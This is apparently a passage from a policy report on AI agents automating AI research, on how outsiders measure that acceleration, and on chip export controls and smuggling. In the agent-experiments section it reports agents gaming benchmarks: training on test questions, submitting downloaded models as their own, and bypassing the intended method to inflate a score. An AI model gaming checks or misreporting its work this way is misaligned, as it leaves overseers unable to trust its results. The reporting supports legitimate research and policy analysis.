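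Later agents have gone beyond that. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba built better software around the open-weight model GLM-5.2. One agent chose methods from a library of more than 300 papers, another carried them out, and a third examined the results. They changed only one part of the training process at a time to identify what helped. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 with ordinary coding software and 39.0 with the researchers' software, which put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

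Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, improved the model itself. They recorded stronger models doing post-training on 281 practice tasks, then fine-tuned an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters on the 324 best sessions. Its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. It completed a training run in all 28 tests, up from 15 before the fine-tuning.

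| Model doing the research | Software around it | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None: base models as they are | None | 7.5 |
| None: base models shown worked examples | None | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2 |
| Open-weight 35-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned by Gao and colleagues | Codex | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | Claude Code | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2 |
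| GLM-5.2, open-weight | *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 |
| None: official models from expert teams | None | 51.1 |

The scores are not perfectly comparable. The benchmark's organisers tightened its rules against cheating in July 2026. Gao's group used a slower chip but downloaded useful datasets for its agents in advance, and the group's practice tasks resembled the benchmark. The group did not try to have the model train its own successor.

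These results are discouraging for access controls. Refusing a group an account with a leading developer would hinder it little on this kind of work, because open-weight models do the work about as well as the leading developers' models. The skill also seems easy to copy, since a few hundred recorded sessions from models weaker than GLM-5.2 were enough.

Agents also beat the developers' own versions in some cases, which the averages don't show. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to improve on one test. Someone who wants a model with one dangerous skill could similarly focus on that skill alone. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark gives the agent a quick automatic score, and many harmful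 skills have no such test.

### A research problem with a single score

Post-training a model to do well on a test is mostly engineering with known methods. Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision came closer to original research. The problem is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, just as people might one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

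In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two human researchers spend seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which scored 0.23. They then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for five days. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The models they experimented on had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours.

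The comparison somewhat favors the agents, which had several times as many working hours as the two researchers and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no significant improvement.

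That failure resembles the scale problem in Gundlach's study. The agents had found tricks that suited two particular small models but didn't help a bigger one. The failure came from a single attempt with a crude scoring method, and Wen's group suspects that its own implementation was at fault. Anthropic also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it had one objective number to improve. AI research has plenty of problems like that, including training efficiency, so the result matters for acceleration even if we can learn little from it about research that calls for judgement.

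### Whom the agents help

If AI mainly speeds up experts, the number of experts still limits the number of dangerous projects. If it lets newcomers do the work, many more people could build dangerous models, and checks on who can open an account or download weights matter more. No published trial appears to have given experts and newcomers the same agents and chips and compared the AI research they produced. The evidence from neighbouring fields is indirect.

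The best-known trials of experienced people are in software development. METR (2026) paid open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers had expected to be faster. A second trial began that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

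METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. By then many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

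TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis cannot correct for tasks that never entered the trial. The trials also used 2025 tools, and agents have improved so much since then that the results are now better evidence about how to measure a speed-up than about its present size.

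Language models have greatly improved novices' performance on biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the ordinary internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent overall, and from 17 to 78 per cent on one coding task. On several tests, the assisted novices came close to human experts or outperformed them. The tasks were questions and programming problems with known answers, whereas research also involves choosing the problem and noticing when a result is wrong.

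Experts and novices also use AI differently. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts broke a job into parts, steered the AI and checked its output critically. Novices more often delegated the whole job and checked the result only briefly. People who worked in ways that preserved their own understanding tended to get less of the task done. A newcomer who cares only about the finished model might therefore do quite well by delegating everything, and PostTrainBench shows that an agent can complete a simple project with no human help.

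Expertise still mattered in the agent experiments. Better software, which someone had to design, added 7 points to GLM-5.2's score. Wen's agents made much faster progress when the researchers started each one in a different direction, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

Agents also cheated. In PostTrainBench, some trained on the test questions or submitted a downloaded, finished model as their own. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually correct. The researchers caught the cheating because they knew what a real solution would look like. A newcomer who relied on the score alone could waste weeks and much of a small compute budget on improvements that did not exist.

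## Measurements inside AI companies, and who gets to see them

A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour and refusals to work without AI hampered METR's second trial of programmers, according to Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A similar trial on AI researchers would probably have the same problems. The alternative is to observe research inside the leading companies. Observation can't show how fast they would have moved without AI, but it covers real work at full scale. However, the companies own the data and mostly decide who sees it.

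### What the companies report

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, it reported more than 45 times the 2024 level in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). It is far more likely that the volume of code has stopped tracking useful work than that engineers became five or six times as productive in about three months.

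In September, Anthropic tried to measure the research itself more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its own models rated how far AI had directed the company's research and development. They estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that "leading" includes consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. The increase is striking, but Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, and the share of work it leads doesn't measure how fast research is moving. If AI leads many small projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the share rises while the pace hardly changes.

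Another internal test covered judgement, which the agent experiments mostly left out. Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

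OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set this goal itself and, as Fortune (2026) noted, used its own metrics to judge whether it had succeeded. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available compute also grew substantially, so nobody can tell how many of the extra experiments came from the agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

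### More code, but not many more products

Two field studies from 2026 suggest how large that lag can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

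Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If writing code takes half the time needed for a release, and AI makes that work ten times faster, the release still takes 55 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times faster overall. The other half of the original time goes to review, testing and deciding what to build. The Next Web reports that human code review has already become a constraint at Anthropic.

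The speedup from AI tools at ordinary software firms is an imperfect guide to the speedup for a motivated actor, who needs only one working model and no customers, and can skip review. A careless builder may therefore gain more speed from the same tools than a careful one, but also have more failed runs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside study of a frontier company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast,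 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of starting point also affects the estimate. In a similar analysis in the spring, Anthropic got a speed-up of 1.86 if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it changed one model later. There were very few models after the break.

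The data on unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most employees could use it, which outsiders normally never learn.

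Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate could be too high or too low because Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and because the benchmarks are running out of questions that its newest models can't answer.

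It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent by its subjective estimate. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and there was no consensus among the staff. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen early signs of this.

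The public version supports a speed-up of some kind reasonably well. But readers have to trust METR on the most important part of the argument, that AI caused most of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material.

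### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through, step by step, whether such a figure could fit with progress that has only doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

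A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose compute keeps growing at its earlier rate. To double the total growth rate, software progress has to become three times as fast if software supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. Under the square-root formula, if the compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the required gain in software progress. Cotra uses a gain of two to three times, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to around 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

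That is close to the employees' 12, but the agreement depends on the formula. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, ten times the gain of about fourfold it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a speed-up of around 5 would be enough. If 40 is right, a labour speed-up of 12 can't explain a doubling, and if 5 is right, it should have produced more than a doubling.

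The calculation also bears on compute controls. Under the harmonic formula, starting from equal amounts of labour and compute, no amount of extra labour can more than double research output. Doubling overall progress through AI labour alone would require a larger increase than that, so such a result would count against the formula and suggest that AI can partly make up for scarce experiments. But at an overall speed-up of 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval, software progress needs to be only 1.75 to 2 times as fast, which is nearly or fully consistent with the formula. METR's result gives some support to the view that AI labour is a good substitute for experiments at a company with enormous compute, but it doesn't show how a group with few chips would fare.

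### Why other measurements disagree

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested as explanations that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looks for acceleration by fitting several curves to the scores and comparing them. Some are straight lines, some change slope once, and some bend steadily upwards. As of August 2026 it had found no general speed-up. This is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a company can accelerate while the field as a whole does not, and Epoch AI had no access to the unreleased models that changed METR's assessment. The two versions of the index probably also contain different tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start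 of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent work, while progress in mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, AI that speeds up coding would show up in Anthropic's index first.

OpenAI's data suggest the opposite of Epoch AI's. In November, the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, since each further drop normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

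Seven times faster on this scale does not mean that models' capabilities are improving seven times faster. The figure leaves out post-training, which now accounts for much of a model's skill. It also can't show how much AI contributed, because bigger training runs, better data and better algorithms can all lower the loss, whether people or AI came up with them. The figure is still good evidence that something changed at OpenAI in 2026, and it makes Anthropic's acceleration look less like a quirk of one company's benchmarks.

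### Indicators for outsiders

Toner and colleagues complain that information about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a set of metrics that companies and third parties could track routinely. One is the capital share of research spending, meaning the part spent on compute rather than people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, though it also rises when training runs get bigger. Another is how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to checking agents' work would show which tasks AI has taken over. A third is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight, which is evidence of whether people still control the research.

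No single metric would be enough. A company can raise its code count without getting faster, and a change in spending can have several causes. But if the capital share, the use of researchers' time and the benchmark trend all moved together, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. No regulator has yet used the full set of metrics, so its value is untested in practice.

Anthropic's September proposal covers similar topics with three measures: how much research AI leads, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which is plausible, since chips and their running hours are easier to count than ideas. However, according to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, and Anthropic dropped the check midway, before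 METR had reached any conclusion.

### What the law requires

Most rules for AI models take effect when a company releases a model, but automated research happens earlier, while the company is using the model internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers this period. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

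The statute has two large gaps. First, the summaries go to the state and not to the public, and a company has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. Second, the statute defines catastrophic risk by its outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a doubling in the speed of a company's research doesn't by itself require a report. If progress does double in speed, the three months between summaries will cover six months of progress at the old pace.

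New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline helps after something has gone wrong, but developers would not have to report a steady acceleration in AI development under this rule, because it is not an incident. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any American state. The audits do not begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

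The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must consider the ability to automate AI research, which the code lists among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Timing is a weakness, because the Act's duties for models centre on those a company places on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to design its successor might qualify for this exemption, at least until the successor goes on sale.

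The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, could give outsiders more access to the companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Until those standards exist, it is unclear whether the auditors will look at automated research. Companies can also withdraw, because the commitments are voluntary.

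### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit would have missed most of what METR saw. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are weaker than bank supervision because the companies can end them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

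Still, outside reviewers have caught problems that readers of company reports could not. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey used to support the argument was small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

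The August report provides a stronger example. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under a twofold speedup and considered a higher true figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

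The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless given the size of the errors, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that the company has passed this threshold, whereas Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so. The company that makes the measurement also decides whether it has passed the threshold and how much of the evidence others can read. METR has an interest of its own as well, and acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

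Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is serious because, if he is right, full publication would speed up the developers that other measures try to slow. Giving evaluators or a regulator confidential access avoids most of that problem. Publishing even the headline figure could lead competitors to automate faster.

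### Which actors come into view

Visibility into AI companies helps governments judge when stronger measures might be needed, and it would help them check whether a company was keeping to a waiting period or a speed limit. It can do this fairly well for established developers, but it doesn't directly delay anyone. It could also help catch some insiders. An evaluator with an employee's access to logs might notice a researcher using an unreleased model for a private project, though METR's assessment covered the company's overall pace and did not test this.

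Small groups escape these measurements almost entirely. A group that adapts downloaded weights on eight chips has almost no revenue, and its training runs are thousands of times below California's threshold. Nobody has to report its work, and no evaluator will ask to work inside it. A foreign developer that copies an American model is bound only by the rules of the places where it operates, and the evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover it. Covert state projects also remain hidden, because they would not file reports or admit evaluators.

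## The record of chip export controls

A state project that files no reports and admits no evaluators still needs chips. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most capable chips out of China. These export controls are by far the largest real test of compute controls. They target a whole country, so they are only indirect evidence about a rule for dangerous projects, but they give an idea of how much compute a determined buyer can get when a powerful government tries to prevent it.

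### Why governments can control chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made by a handful of suppliers, to receive data as fast as they can process it. Barnett expects new production to be much easier for governments to track than chips already sold. He thinks a way to make chips without giant factories is unlikely soon, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

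Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. American law also covers many chips that never enter the United States, through a provision that applies export rules to foreign goods made with American technology. Washington needs this provision to control what TSMC sells.

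### The rules since 2022

The 2022 rules required a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips but similar arithmetic speed. The government stopped those sales a year later, but DeepSeek had already bought the H800s it used to train its V3 model. In late 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. Restricting memory and equipment also limits which chips China can make for itself.

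The Bureau's much more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

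In January 2026, the administration created a legal way to export Nvidia's H200 to China. The chip has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. The Bureau had previously refused licences by default, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. A supplier could send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

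Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products in the quarter to 25 October, perhaps 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping and did not explain why. Beijing had also been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By late 2026, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval, more than Nvidia had sold under the licences.

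The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### How much compute China has

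Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies owned. Their share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from how much compute Chinese AI services seem to need and got almost the same number. It is reassuring that the two did not compare results until they had finished, but the second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork and said that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

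Chinese factories have not made up the difference. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a forum post, cites an average of published estimates that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000 H200-equivalents. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives a lower figure of 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the Ascend 910C class and attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If a 910C has 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, as the forum post says, that is 150,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the shipments of the American company Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips and shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count.

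Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. These statements fit the ownership figures, though companies have reasons to complain about sanctions and to excuse a weaker product.

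### What smugglers got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers have used several indirect methods. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips in listings for servers and about 400 in listings for separate cards. Together, the listings implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock or advertise it twice, and the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in total in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

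Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative journalism, which together point to nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is higher, at 660,000 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), because much smuggling goes undetected. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a much larger mismatch for Taiwan, with China recording 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there.

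Legal trade can explain most of that ratio. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its next stop, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The same customs code also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. Using these figures and private data, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. This is within Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year.

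Nvidia has become less sceptical about smuggling. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through customers of customers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections of the shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is investigating.

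Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of the trade. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025. The wider network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Smuggling also makes later controls harder. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records that inspectors would use to find them. If governments agreed to monitor all large clusters, China could have trouble proving that it had declared everything, even if it had.

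### What 10,000 smuggled chips could train

Suppose one project obtains 10,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, at the same chip speed and utilisation as in the earlier calculations, the project can perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is three times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and just under a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law. Crossing either threshold creates duties for the developer but does not prohibit the training run, and a covert project would ignore those duties.

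| Chips, at 40 per cent utilisation | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 years | 990 years |
| 760 | 12.5 months | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The calculation assumes that the chips are in one place and work well together. Smuggled chips reach many separate buyers, and a project that needs 10,000 of them has to find a site, power and engineers without attracting attention. But according to the Reuters report, several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, so a cluster of this size doesn't depend on smuggling.

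Limits on the size of a cluster could miss a large training run on a smaller cluster. Proposals for regulation often set the limit at 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Ten thousand H100s reach a tenth of that speed but pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. A regulator who cares about the finished model would need a much lower limit on clusters, or a way to check how long each training run lasts.

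### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could often rent them in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Most of the upper figure comes from taking American cloud companies' chips and subtracting those that American AI developers rent. That figure is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million from all sources. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and may not track it.

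The November rule requires a licence when a seller knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides compute above a threshold to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed that also accounts for numerical precision. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their work count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips, and centres that already serve them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

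This requires data centres to check their own customers. They have to find out who directly or indirectly owns each one, because a company registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. Banks have done similar checks for decades to prevent money laundering, and shell companies still regularly get past them. No results are available yet from the first weeks of the new checks.

The effect on ordinary business was immediate. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that banks paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the firm's count of delayed or cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion. Some of that compute would have gone to customers with no interest in frontier models.

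Large gaps remain. A Chinese company could rent just under 760 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. Even one of these clusters could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, estimated earlier at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five months. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, a reckless developer in France or Brazil can rent as much as it can afford. A cloud provider could ask every large customer what it was training, but the American rule doesn't require it to.

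### Checking where a chip is

A location check could show whether an exported chip reached the destination on its licence and stayed there. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make a distant chip seem near.

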